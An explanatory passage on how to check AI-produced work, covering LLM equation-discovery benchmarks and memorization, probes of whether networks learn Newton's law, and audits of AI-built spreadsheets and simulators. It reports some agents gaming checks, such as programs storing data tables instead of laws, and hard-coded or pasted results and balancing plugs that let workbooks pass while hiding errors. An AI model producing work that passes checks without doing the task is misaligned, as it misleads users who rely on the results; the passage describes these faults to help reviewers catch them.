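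For validity, the researchers took a list of requirements from the papers on each problem. A formula might have to stay positive, rise with a particular input or contain a particular term. An LLM judge tests the formula against the list, running it on chosen inputs where possible. On a sample that five experts also marked, the judge agreed with their majority on 92% of the requirements. The score is

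validity = a × M ÷ N

where M is the number of requirements that the formula meets and N is the number on the list. The factor a is normally 1, but it is 0 if the program contains a lookup table, copies of the data or too many fitted constants. Without this rule, an agent could score well on fit by submitting a program that stores the data instead of a law. Depending on the LLM, between 0% and 9.3% of submissions broke the rule.

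On one problem, agents had to describe how readily gold captures neutrons of different energies. Qwen3.7-Max produced the formula with the best fit, which scored 0.73, well above the published formula. The model's formula had a second resonance (a peak in neutron capture) near 47 electronvolts that is not in the data. It met two of the five requirements and broke the rule on constants and lookup tables, so its validity score was 0.

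To see how often this sort of conflict arises, the researchers compared all 9,279 pairs of formulas for the same problem that differed in fit. The better-fitting formula also had the higher validity in 53.6% of pairs, counting ties in validity as half, compared with the 50% expected if fit and validity were unrelated. The share rose to 66.4% among pairs whose fit scores differed by at least 0.4, so a large gap in fit is some evidence about validity. Ties pull these figures towards 50%, and there may be many, since the lists in the experts' sample averaged only about seven requirements.

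The table gives scores for six of the LLMs as percentages, so the best published formula would score 50 for fit. The last column comes from the benchmark's other setting.

| LLM | Fit | Validity | Recovery of a hidden law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9 | 80.2 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0 | 81.3 | 49.8 |
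| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

In that setting, SciLaws-Parallel, agents receive no data and have to experiment on a simulator. For each problem, the researchers changed the structure of a published formula, for example by adding a term for how the ground absorbs earthquake waves over distance. They fitted the new law's constants to real data, added realistic noise and hid the law from the agents. An agent can choose up to ten batches of inputs and see the outputs. It scores 0.5 for recovering the published formula, 0.75 for also finding most of the added terms and 1 for the whole law. Because the agent sets the inputs, it can vary one while holding another fixed, which nobody could do with the company's records of advertising and season.

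GPT-6 recovered the whole hidden law on 42% of problems. Its average score in this setting was 14 points higher than GPT-5.5's, but its gains in fit and validity were only about one point and could be due to the choice of problems. The gains may differ because the fixed data often don't determine the law, so a more capable agent has little more to find in them. But the scores measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether this is the reason.

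Agents that fit real data well on average also tend to recover hidden laws, with a correlation of 0.83 across LLMs. But a good fit is little evidence that any one equation captures the underlying law, because the correlation across GPT-6's own problems is only 0.06. For example, when GPT-5.5 modeled atmospheric carbon dioxide from real measurements, it submitted a cubic trend with seasonal cycles that beat the published formula, scoring 0.78 for fit. With the simulator, it tried an exponential curve, which was the right type, but then submitted a quadratic and scored 0.25.

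### When the LLM already knows the formula

An LLM can also find the right formula without learning anything from the data. Older tests of equation search often used 120 problems from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, whose equations appear in many textbooks. *LLM-SR* reports that its search reached a low error on these problems within very few rounds, often in the first. The LLM also gave the Feynman equations a much higher probability than new ones. Both results suggest that the LLM was recalling memorized equations.

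SciLaws-Bench directly measures how many formulas LLMs have memorized. The researchers gave each LLM the names, units and typical ranges of the variables but no data, and asked for the standard formula five times. They counted a formula as memorized if at least three answers had the same form as the best published formula. Claude Opus 5.5 had memorized 44% of the formulas. GPT-6 had memorized 34%, compared with 76% on the Feynman problems. Of the 118 formulas, all 14 LLMs had memorized 11, and no LLM had memorized another 46.

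In the simulator setting, memorization helped agents recover the familiar part of a law but not the new part. Agents recovered the published form in 92% of attempts when every LLM had memorized it and in 61% when none had. They recovered the whole altered law in about 12 to 13% of attempts in both cases. On a problem about how substances absorb light, all 14 LLMs found the textbook Beer–Lambert law, but none found the full law that governed the simulator.

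*LLM-SRBench* reduces the benefit of memory in two ways. For 111 of its problems, its developers rearranged a known equation to solve for a different quantity. Newton's law of gravitation, for instance, normally gives the force between two bodies, but rearranged, it gives the distance between them. The other 128 problems combine familiar scientific terms with plausible invented ones. The developers kept an equation only if a computer could solve it, it was new in its context and experts found it plausible. *A-SR* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test another search method, warns that memory may still help, because a rearranged equation can contain recognizable pieces and a problem's description can give hints.

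Outside a benchmark, it is legitimate for an LLM to draw on memory, since a well-established law can help where the data are inconclusive. The reviewer still needs to check that the law applies to the case at hand. An easy way to learn where the equation's form came from is to ask the LLM for the formula in a fresh session, without the data. If it returns the same equation, it may have used the data for little more than setting the constants, and the reviewer should look for separate evidence that the textbook conditions hold.

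### Testing a model that has no readable equation

A neural network may predict a physical system very accurately without containing any equation that a reviewer can read. Kepler predicted the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses, while Newton explained the orbits through a force that also governs falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

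Their method, the inductive bias probe, is easiest to follow in one of the simpler experiments. A network learns to predict the moves of a counter along a row of five squares. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both take the counter from the first square to the second. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random. They then fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on a small set of move sequences, each paired with the label of the square where it ends. Finally, they look at how the network labels other sequences, and repeat the process with new random labels.

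A small dataset can't determine every answer, so the network fills the gaps using its existing tendencies, which researchers call its inductive bias. If the network keeps track of the counter's square, it will give the same label to two sequences that end on the same square, and often different labels to sequences that end on different squares. A transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, scored 0.48 for the first property and 0.68 for the second, on scales where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, even though the move it predicted as most likely was always legal.

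Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so the researchers made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of those quantities. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset. The copies often made similar predictions for very different physical situations and different predictions for similar ones.

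They also fine-tuned the network on the true gravitational force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems and used symbolic regression to fit an equation to its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the regression instead returned a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. It returned a different equation for each of the five samples.

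In the same test, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law for all five samples from the predictions of a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The fine-tuning data were therefore sufficient for a model that used the right quantities. The strange formulas deserve less weight, because symbolic regression always returns a formula, and an odd one may just be the best short summary of bad predictions. It is safer to conclude that the network did not extrapolate according to Newton's law.

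Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks learn only as much as their training task requires. Networks trained on the board game Othello support this idea. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal next moves right. In a smaller experiment, they gave three LLMs from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's path and the force at 10 of 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining points were poor, but the experiment covered only five solar systems and was not a full probe.

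*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the orbit network's design and found that a different design gave a different result. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training it had no information that neighbouring bins were close together. Even after training, its internal representation of the bins matched their true positions only roughly (an R² of 0.86), and a network that can't represent distance accurately will have difficulty learning a law that depends on it.

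Liu and colleagues instead gave their network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to handle imperfect inputs.

The last change limited how many past positions the network received. Given 100, it learned something like Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues could read the size and shape of the orbit from its internal activity almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When the network received only two positions, the pattern reversed, and they could read the force with an R² of about 0.999.

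A short calculation shows why two positions might have this effect. For a small time step, the next position is roughly

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The network already has both positions, so it only has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

The networks that saw more of the past also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing a network by accuracy would therefore have picked one without Newton's law. The difference could matter if something knocked the planet off course. The old ellipse would then predict its path poorly, while a rule based on force would still work from the planet's new position and velocity. Liu and colleagues expect an advantage of this kind but did not test it.

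Liu and colleagues' result doesn't overturn the earlier one, because they used a simpler problem, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, and a different test. They showed that one can read the force from the network's activity, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network relies on the right quantities when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues point out that a network can contain readable information that it doesn't use. And Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law.

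Both methods require the reviewer to propose a mechanism to test for. The inductive bias probe also requires fine-tuning the model many times, and reading the model's internal activity requires access to its weights, so a reviewer who has only the model's predictions can use neither method.

### Checks on a finished equation

Checking an equation takes much less work and starts with the units. Terms that an equation adds together must have the same units, and the input to a cosine, logarithm or exponential must be a pure number. One of the force laws from the orbit network contained e raised to the power of a mass. Switching from kilograms to tonnes would change the shape of that law, so it can't be a law of nature as written. The check is weaker when an equation has fitted constants, because they can have whatever units are needed. The spring's cubic, for example, passes if 0.2 is in centimetres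 per cubic kilogram.

Limiting cases are often more revealing. The reviewer sets an input to zero, or makes it very large, and compares the model's output with what must happen there. The cubic fails this test because it predicts a nonzero stretch when there is no weight on the spring. For a model of turbulent air or water, Wang and colleagues required the turbulent stress to vanish at a solid wall and to grow with the cube of the distance close to it. The reviewer can also vary one input across its range to check that the output moves in the right direction. The SciLaws-Bench judge does this while holding the other inputs at their medians, which could miss a fault that appears only when another input is unusually high or low.

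If an equation describes change over time, a reviewer can also check whether it preserves quantities that should stay constant, such as the total energy of a planet orbiting alone around its star. The reviewer runs the equation forward for many steps and watches whether the energy drifts. This check would have exposed the planets that fell into the sun. It applies only where nothing adds or removes energy, so it would wrongly reject a good model of a pendulum slowed by friction.

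Simulating a fitted model over a long period is a useful test even when no quantity should stay constant. Yang and colleagues built an agent that looks for symmetries in the data, such as a law that stays the same when one rotates the system, and uses them to narrow the search for equations. On ten systems of paired differential equations, it recovered 75% of the equations from clean data, against 40% for PySR. Its average error over a single step was a quarter of PySR's (0.04 against 0.16), but by the end of a long simulation its average error was slightly higher (1.65 against 1.56). A few extreme cases affect all these error averages.

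Extrapolating rival formulas can show that the data don't settle which one is right. On a SciLaws-Bench problem about how electric charge is spread inside a proton, GPT-5.4-mini tried six formulas that fitted 37 measurements about equally well. At the far end of the test range, about three times beyond the data, their predictions ran from 0.088 to 1.02. A reviewer who has the rival formulas can find such a disagreement without new measurements, which is a reason to ask an agent for the candidates it rejected. Those candidates may also be better than its final choice. When GPT-5.4-mini picked the best of five of its own formulas, 60% of the time another candidate was better on fit or validity and at least as good on the other.

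An equation can also fail by giving values known to be false when it is extrapolated. The quadratic that GPT-5.5 submitted for carbon dioxide tracks the simulated record from 1958 to 2026. For 1800, it gives about 543 parts per million, well above both the real level of about 280 and the 428 it gives for 2026. This is a fair test of a proposed law, though it would be unfair to a short-term forecast because the agent only had data from 1958 onwards.

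Finally, the reviewer can compare the number of fitted constants with the number of independent measurements. The cubic has four constants for four measurements, so its perfect fit is no evidence for it. If the equation comes as code, the count of constants should include lookup tables, long lists of numbers and separate rules for particular ranges. An equation with very few constants can still lack a sound mechanism, as cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) does. A good equation may also need many constants, and the published formula for the carbon dioxide record has 12.

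None of these checks can distinguish between the advertising and season equations for sales, because each equation has two constants, has consistent units and gives sales of 10 when its input is zero. Telling them apart still requires an experiment like eBay's.

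## Checking the formulas in an AI-built spreadsheet

A spreadsheet model consists of many small equations, usually one to a cell. In *MBABench*, a benchmark from Columbia Business School, AI agents build complete financial workbooks. The reference solutions use functions such as SUM about 43,000 times on average, though the median is 933. Most cells will show a plausible number even if their formulas are wrong.

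### How a three-statement model fits together

Many business workbooks are three-statement models, which forecast a company's profit and loss statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement together. The profit and loss statement subtracts costs, including interest on debt, from sales. Any profit that the company doesn't pay out as dividends adds to equity, the owners' stake, on the balance sheet. The cash flow statement starts from the same profit, adjusts it for items that affect profit and cash at different times (such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for yet), then adds borrowing and subtracts repayments and equipment purchases. The resulting change in cash goes to the balance sheet. If these links are right, assets equal liabilities plus equity without further adjustment, so modellers usually include a check that the two sides match. The debt on the balance sheet then determines the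 next interest payment, which affects profit again.

### Two faults that leave the totals looking right

Suppose a company has an operating profit of 20 and debt of 100 at 5% interest. It pays interest of 5, so its pre-tax profit is 15. An AI system building the workbook types 5 in the interest cell instead of the formula "debt × rate". The workbook shows the correct pre-tax profit, but if someone changes the rate to 8%, it still shows 15 when it should show 12.

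The balance check doesn't catch this fault, because the workbook uses the same typed 5 to calculate both profit and cash. At a rate of 8%, equity and cash are both 3 too high, so the two sides still match.

The other fault, calculating equity as assets minus debt, disables the balance check itself. FM magazine's *Excel modelling* (2025) gives a typical check, a formula that returns 1 if assets minus liabilities differ from equity after rounding, and 0 if they agree. If equity comes from the same subtraction, the check compares a number with itself and always returns 0. Suppose the workbook shows assets of 150 and debt of 100, but assets should be 140 because cash is overstated by 10. The workbook calculates equity as 50, and the check returns 0 despite the error. Equity is then a balancing figure, or plug, a number set to whatever makes two totals agree.

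Calculating closing equity as opening equity plus the profit the company keeps exposes the gap. If opening equity was 25 and the company keeps its whole profit of 15 (ignoring tax and dividends), closing equity should be 40.

| | Equity as a balancing figure | Equity built up from profit |
|---|---|---|
| Assets, with cash overstated by 10 | 150 | 150 |
| Debt | 100 | 100 |
| Equity | 150 − 100 = 50 | 25 + 15 = 40 |
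| Debt plus equity | 150 | 140 |
| Gap | 0 | 10 |

AI tools have produced both faults. Feldman (2026), in *Ranking the Best AI Tools for Financial Modeling*, asked four of them to build a three-statement model of Apple. None calculated interest from the company's cash and debt, and most used balancing figures instead of linking the statements properly. Two also gave slightly wrong historical figures that still added up to the correct subtotals. Feldman's firm sells training in financial modelling. The test used LLMs that newer versions have since replaced, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

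### Mapping inputs to outputs

Most practical advice on reviewing spreadsheets comes from accountants, public auditors and specialist firms, while US guidance on bank models doesn't cover simple spreadsheet arithmetic. *How to review a spreadsheet* (2021), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), recommends checking the workbook's layout first, then its inputs and outputs, and individual formulas last. With an AI-built workbook, it makes sense to look for results typed in as numbers before testing the inputs, because those results won't change when the inputs do.

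The UK National Audit Office's *Framework to review models* (2022) suggests that reviewers try to draw a simple picture of the model or describe it in lay terms. For the company above, the picture would show debt and the interest rate determining interest, interest reducing profit, and profit feeding into cash and equity. The reviewer then compares the picture with the links in the workbook. Excel's Trace Precedents command shows which cells a formula uses, and Trace Dependents shows which formulas use a cell.

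Both faults are visible at this stage. In the first, the typed interest cell has no precedents and the interest rate has no dependents. ICAEW lists unused inputs, such as this rate, among the things to look for. In the second, the equity cell traces back to assets and debt, not to profit.

Checking a large workbook requires an overview of its cells. *A Typical Model Audit Approach* (2007), which describes how audit firms in the City of London work, mentions maps that replace each cell's contents with a single letter, such as L for a label or F for a formula. A typed number in the middle of a row of formulas is easy to spot on such a map. The auditors may also print the map and tick off every cell they have examined.

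Links between cells are hard to map when formulas use OFFSET or INDIRECT. These functions use the values in other cells to determine which cell to read, so a formula may read different cells after an input changes. Excel also allows "very hidden" sheets, which do not appear in the usual list of hidden sheets, so ICAEW recommends comparing the number of visible tabs with Excel's count of sheets.

A map of the formulas shows which quantities the workbook connects, but those connections may not exist in the real company. For example, the workbook may calculate sales from advertising even though advertising doesn't affect the company's sales.

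### Finding typed-in numbers and balancing figures

Excel can find most typed-in numbers automatically. In *Spotting Inconsistencies and Plugs*, Bastick recommends the Go To Special command, which can select every constant in a range. Running it on the part of the workbook that should contain only calculations would immediately reveal the typed interest.

It would not find a number inside a formula. If the interest cell contained "=100*5%", Excel would treat it as a formula, even though the calculation would ignore the debt and rate cells, just as the typed 5 does. *Risk Assessment For Spreadsheet Developments* (2008) includes formulas like this among those that need extra checks. One of its examples is a tax calculation that multiplies by 17.5% instead of referring to a cell that holds the tax rate. A reviewer can find these by reading the formulas or using specialist audit software.

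Some typed numbers are harmless. Historical figures have to be typed or imported somewhere, and the number of months in a year won't change. ICAEW's rule is that a formula should never contain a number that might need to change.

The wording of a request can affect how many values an AI system hard-codes instead of calculating with formulas. Bastick tested ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for FM magazine's *Financial modelling with AI* (2025) and found that asking for outputs tended to produce hard-coded results. Asking for the formulas often produced incorrect ones, which gave different results from the numbers first displayed. These tests are old, but it is still useful to compare an agent's formulas with the numbers in its report, because if the formulas don't reproduce those numbers, at least one of the two is wrong.

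Balancing figures are harder to find because they can be formulas. A reviewer can look for cells that subtract one total from another, and for vaguely labelled lines such as "other" or "adjustment" that have no source. ICAEW notes that modellers sometimes use a balancing figure to deal with rounding, but that one usually indicates a problem elsewhere.

*Augmenting Financial Modelling with AI* (Schnoor, 2026) provides a checklist of 100 questions for AI-built models. Two of them are whether the balance sheet balances without a plug and whether the change in every balance sheet item appears on the cash flow statement. If the extra 10 of cash in the example never passed through the cash flow statement, answering the second question would both reveal and locate the error.

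Some legitimate items look like plugs. For example, a company with a revolving credit facility can borrow to cover a shortage of cash, so its borrowing adjusts to fill a gap. The borrowing figure is legitimate if the workbook calculates it from the forecast cash flows rather than from the difference between the two sides of the balance sheet.

### Comparing formulas along a row

In most financial models, each column is a period, so the formulas along a row should usually be copies of one another. Modellers call this the "one row, one formula" rule. *SpreadsheetArena* (2026), a platform where people vote between AI-made workbooks, cites it as an established professional practice.

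In Excel's normal display, a formula changes as it is copied across a row. If cell D9 adds 1 to the cell on its left, its formula is "=C9+1", and the copy in E9 is "=D9+1". Excel's R1C1 mode shows both as "=RC[-1]+1", meaning the cell one column to the left, plus 1, so any formula that differs from its neighbours stands out. The shortcut Ctrl+\ automatically selects the cells that don't match. It would select a 5 typed in year 3 if the other years had formulas, but would select nothing if the AI had typed 5 in every year.

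The comparison also leaves the reviewer with much less to read. Once they know that 60 monthly formulas are copies, they only have to read one, but carefully, because any mistake in it occurs 60 times. ICAEW warns that because most formulas in a workbook will be correct, a reviewer can become complacent and accept one that only looks plausible.

Formulas can also be copied consistently and still be wrong. *MBABench* gives an example with an exchange rate in cell B1 and a list of prices starting in B5. The formula "=B5*B1" converts the first price correctly. Copied down one row, it becomes "=B6*B2", which no longer refers to the exchange rate. The two formulas are identical in R1C1 mode, so comparing them does not reveal the error. The correct formula is "=B5*$B$1", in which the dollar signs keep the reference to B1 fixed.

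Some rows should not use the same formula in every period. A loan may have a single final repayment, and a company valuation usually adds the value of all later years only in the last forecast year. Bastick found that Copilot tended to repeat such one-off calculations in every period. A check for mismatched formulas would miss this mistake, because all the formulas in the row would match.

### Changing one input at a time

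Next, the reviewer changes an input and compares the result with a prediction made beforehand. Writing the prediction down first matters because it is easy to find a reason for almost any number after seeing it. For the company above, the predictions are simple:

| Change | Correct pre-tax profit | Profit with interest typed as 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 |
| Rate from 5% to 8% | 12 | 15 |
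| Rate from 5% to 0% | 20 | 15 |
| Operating profit from 20 to 30 | 25 | 25 |

The last row shows that a test checks only the formulas that depend on the changed input. Reviewers with limited time can start with the inputs that most influence the decision. The National Audit Office suggests finding these by changing each assumption by a standard amount, such as 1% up and down, and by setting it to its lowest and highest plausible values.

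Small changes to a spreadsheet's inputs may not test important formulas. In one *MBABench* example, a company pays 2% extra interest if its debt is more than four times its earnings, and 1% extra if it is more than three times. With debt of $10 million and earnings of $2.2 million, the ratio is about 4.5. Raising earnings by 1% correctly leaves the interest rate unchanged, but raising them to $2.6 million brings the ratio down to about 3.8, so the extra interest should fall to 1%. A reviewer needs to test values on both sides of each threshold.

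Watching the balance check during these tests can help catch typed-in numbers. For example, on a loan of 100, the profit calculation might use the interest rate correctly while the cash flow statement contains a typed interest payment of 5. The balance sheet balances at 5%, but raising the rate to 8% lowers equity by 3 and leaves cash unchanged, so the check fails by 3 unless equity is calculated as a balancing figure.

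If nothing changes, the reviewer should first check that Excel is recalculating. Users sometimes switch large workbooks to manual calculation, and by default Excel also stops updating formulas that form a loop. Such a loop can be deliberate. If a company pays interest on its average debt over the year, the interest affects its cash, which affects how much it borrows, which in turn affects the interest.

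These tests compare the workbook with the reviewer's understanding of the business, which may also be wrong or incomplete. Suppose a workbook multiplies a price of 10 by 100 orders to get revenue of 1,000. Raising the price to 12 gives 1,200, as someone reading the formula would predict. But if the higher price drives away 20 customers who each place one order, real revenue will be 960. The formulas work as designed, but the model omits the effect of price on demand. ICAEW points out that review software can't identify what might be missing, so someone who knows the business has to check for omissions.

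### Trying extreme values

The correct results for extreme inputs are often obvious. ICAEW suggests setting all the inputs to zero and investigating any output that isn't zero. If interest were typed in as 5 instead of calculated from debt, the company would have no debt and no operating profit but would still report a pre-tax loss of 5. This test can reveal many typed amounts at once, but it misses typed percentages, because 17.5% of zero is zero.

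Entering large values tests limits that the normal forecast never reaches. If a company owes 100 and repays 20 a year, a four-year forecast looks fine even if the model has no rule to stop repayments once the debt reaches zero. When the reviewer raises the repayment to 30, the debt falls to −20 in the fourth year. Schnoor's checklist includes checking that the model prevents this, and that it prevents depreciation from reducing the value of equipment below zero.

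Health economists use similar tests on models that compare treatments. If two treatments are equally effective, the model should give the same health results for both, apart from differences in side effects. If the discount rate is zero, discounted and undiscounted results should be equal. The reviewer can run either test without knowing the right answer to the original question.

Some workbooks hide errors caused by extreme values with Excel's IFERROR function, which replaces an error message with a value chosen by the modeller, often zero or a blank. A modeller might use it to avoid an error when last year's sales were zero, but it would also hide an unrelated mistake in the same formula. ICAEW recommends testing explicitly for the zero instead.

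An ordinary assumption can also produce extreme results over time. ICAEW gives the example of revenue growing by 10% a year, which may be reasonable for a year or two. After ten years, revenue is about 2.6 times its starting value, so the reviewer should ask what share of the market that represents and whether competitors would allow it.

### Rebuilding a key figure

Finally, the reviewer calculates an important output separately and compares the two results. The National Audit Office suggests repeating the full calculation, for example in different software, or building a simplified version. A simplified version won't match exactly, so the reviewer has to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable. For a debt of 100 at 5%, an annual calculation gives interest of 5. A workbook that compounds monthly could reasonably give 5.12, but a result of 6 would need an explanation.

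The rebuild should start from the original documents, such as the loan agreement, because copying formulas from the workbook would copy their mistakes. Even then, two people can make the same wrong assumption. Someone who rebuilt the revenue forecast above from the same brief would probably also multiply price by a fixed number of orders.

Rebuilding a model takes a lot of work, and Bastick remarks that having to rebuild an AI's model to trust it seems to defeat the purpose. Auditors have found ways to reduce the work. *Spreadsheet Assurance by "Control Around" is a Viable Alternative* (2008) describes how PricewaterhouseCoopers builds a separate "shadow model" from a library of tested formulas instead of rechecking common formulas in every client's spreadsheet. The UK National Audit Office's *What makes a super model* reports that reproducing a government department's model also let its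 auditors automate their quality checks, including more advanced tests of how the outputs respond to changes.

A formal audit can combine reading, testing and rebuilding over several rounds. *Drivers of the Cost of Spreadsheet Audit* (2011) describes the process at Operis, a specialist audit firm. The client sends the workbook with documents such as loan agreements, and Operis returns a list of anomalies. The auditors then examine the revised versions, and towards the end they review what-if calculations chosen by the lending banks. Re-examining each version is sensible for AI-built workbooks too, since an agent asked to fix one formula may change others.

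### Right numbers from wrong formulas

The tasks in *MBABench* come from two financial modelling competitions and a training course. More than 18 agents attempted them. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each workbook with a reference solution and marked it against criteria for accuracy, formulas and formatting. The researchers combined the results into a score out of 100.

In two cases, incorrect formulas produced the right numbers. One task required earnings over the previous twelve months, a rolling total of four quarters. Claude's web agent added up a range of quarters that was off by one but got the expected total because the quarterly figures were so similar. For example, if five quarters have earnings of 25, 26, 24, 25 and 25, the first four and the last four both add up to 100. A reviewer without a reference solution could find this mistake by changing the latest quarter's figure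 from 25 to 125. If the latest total doesn't rise by 100, the formula is leaving that quarter out.

The other case was a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows. The same agent calculated the results outside Excel and pasted them in as values. The values were correct, but the workbook contained no simulation. More generally, the researchers found that ChatGPT Pro and the agents designed to work inside Excel tended to hard-code values, which were usually correct.

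A program that only compared answers would have passed both workbooks, but the LLM judge failed them. It agreed with human experts on 92% of 408 judgements. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the criteria that experts passed and those they failed, was 88%. When the researchers inserted errors into correct workbooks, the judge found all five hard-coded values and all six faulty ranges, but it missed both faulty fixed references, the kind of error in the exchange-rate example. An LLM may do worse in ordinary use, where there is usually no reference solution.

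Agents did worse on harder tasks. The best average score was 92.4 at level 2, where tasks require no deep financial expertise, and 72.6 at level 4, where recent graduates would need help from experienced modellers. Different agents (Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex) achieved these scores, so the gap doesn't measure how much any one agent's performance fell. The scores also include formatting, so a score of 72.6 doesn't mean that 72.6% of the formulas were right.

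### Right formulas with wrong numbers

The evaluation company Vals AI found the opposite pattern with its *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), which has 103 tasks from investment banking and private equity. Each task would take a human expert at least five hours. Agents attempt each task twice, once by filling in a template and once by building the workbook from scratch. An LLM judge marks the workbooks built from scratch against a list of checks. Numerical checks compare values with an expert's solution, formula checks test whether cells refer to the right inputs, and presentation checks cover features such as colour coding and sources. The table gives the percentage scores of five LLMs on version 1.0.

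| LLM | Numerical | Formula | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 | 89 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 | 89 | 82 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62 | 88 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60 | 89 | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 48 | 73 | 64 |

Vals AI explains that a formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even if one of those cells contains a wrong number. Suppose an agent enters the company's debt as 110 instead of 100. The formulas for interest and pre-tax profit are right, but their results, 5.5 and 14.5, are wrong. The longer the chain of calculations, the more numbers one mistake affects. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of company data but 70% on valuations based on future cash flows and on models of debt-funded buyouts, which both involve long chains.

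The gap is partly good news for users, because correcting one input may repair many outputs. But testing the formulas won't find the wrong input, so someone has to compare the inputs with the source documents, which ICAEW treats as a separate stage of the review. A formula can also refer to the right cells but combine them wrongly, for instance by adding interest to profit instead of subtracting it. Some of the benchmark's checks also specify the arithmetic.

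For some tasks, the graders also switch the workbook between scenarios, such as an optimistic and a pessimistic forecast, and check the results in each. This should expose most pasted-in results, because they would stay the same in every scenario.

The current version of the benchmark, 1.1, uses a newer LLM as its judge. According to Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an overall score of 77.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 76.5% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 76.0%. These scores include partial credit for incomplete work, and Vals AI warns that even a high score doesn't mean a workbook is ready for a client.

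### Rebuilding published health economic models

In *Validating Generative AI (Claude-in-Excel Add-in)*, published in November 2026, Gupta, van Rensburg and colleagues tested whether Claude could reproduce experts' published models. They gave it four papers and their supplements, each paper describing a model of whether a treatment is worth its cost. They ran the same prompt three times for each model and scored the results against the originals, rather than planting errors for reviewers to find.

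Claude generally wrote sound formulas that the researchers could trace, and it extracted more than 90% of the inputs correctly. Some of the input errors were critical, such as wrong values for patients' survival. The outputs were much less accurate. Accuracy was at most 66% for one important output, the number of extra quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) that a treatment provides. A QALY is a year of life weighted by the patient's health. Accuracy in general varied with the complexity of the model and the data available.

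Claude was also inconsistent about how to structure the calculations, including the length of each time step, the discounting of future results, the rules for moving patients between states of health, and a common adjustment called the half-cycle correction. Suppose 100 patients are alive at the start of a year and 80 at the end. Counting patients at the start gives 100 years of life, and counting them at the end gives 80. The half-cycle correction takes the average, which is 90. All three calculations can have the same inputs and no formula errors.

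An experienced modeller then improved the workbooks with further prompts. Progress levelled off after about six complex prompts, and the whole process took the modeller four to eight hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that Claude could make these models much quicker to build but still needs expert supervision.

A reviewer can find structural choices like these with little effort by running the same prompt several times and comparing the workbooks. Where the workbooks differ, the reviewer can look up the right choice in the source documents or ask an expert. Choices that all the workbooks share still need checking, because the same mistake can appear in every run, just as retrained copies of a predictor can all rely on the same shortcut.

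## Testing AI-written simulations with what-if changes

In November 2026, Abdul-Muumin and colleagues described the loan-processing simulator from the first section, an LLM-written program that follows applications from intake to approval. The program reads from the records how long each applicant took to complete a form, but it never uses that time and instead applies the process's published figure of one day to everyone. Every applicant in the records took exactly one day, so the program reproduced every outcome in all four recorded runs (periods of operation) and passed its history check with a perfect score.

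The fault appears only when someone asks about a different form time. If one applicant, Sarah, had finished the form in one second, the program's answer would be a full day late. Its answers for other applicants waiting for the same staff could also be wrong. This is another case of underspecification, because a program that uses the recorded times and one that ignores them fit these records equally well. But anyone who can run the program can change a form time and see whether the answer changes.

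### Comparing two runs without knowing the right answer

A reviewer who changes how long a form takes may not know what the program should output, because delays affect queues and working out the new finishing times could require a second simulator. Software testers handle this with metamorphic relations, rules about how outputs must change when inputs change. A tester can check such a rule without knowing the right output for either run. Changing one input in a spreadsheet is a similar test, although the reviewer can usually predict the exact result there.

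Suppose a clerk checks completed forms in order of arrival, spending an hour on each. To test the program's answer about Sarah, the reviewer adds an hour to the form time of another applicant, Tom.

| Applicant | Fills in the form | Check ends, as recorded | Check ends if Tom takes an hour longer | Faulty program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uma | Sunday noon to Monday noon | Monday 1:00 pm | Monday 1:00 pm | Monday 1:00 pm |
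| Tom | Monday 2:00 pm to Tuesday 2:00 pm | Tuesday 3:00 pm | Tuesday 4:30 pm | Tuesday 3:00 pm |
| Sarah | Monday 2:30 pm to Tuesday 2:30 pm | Tuesday 4:00 pm | Tuesday 3:30 pm | Tuesday 4:00 pm |

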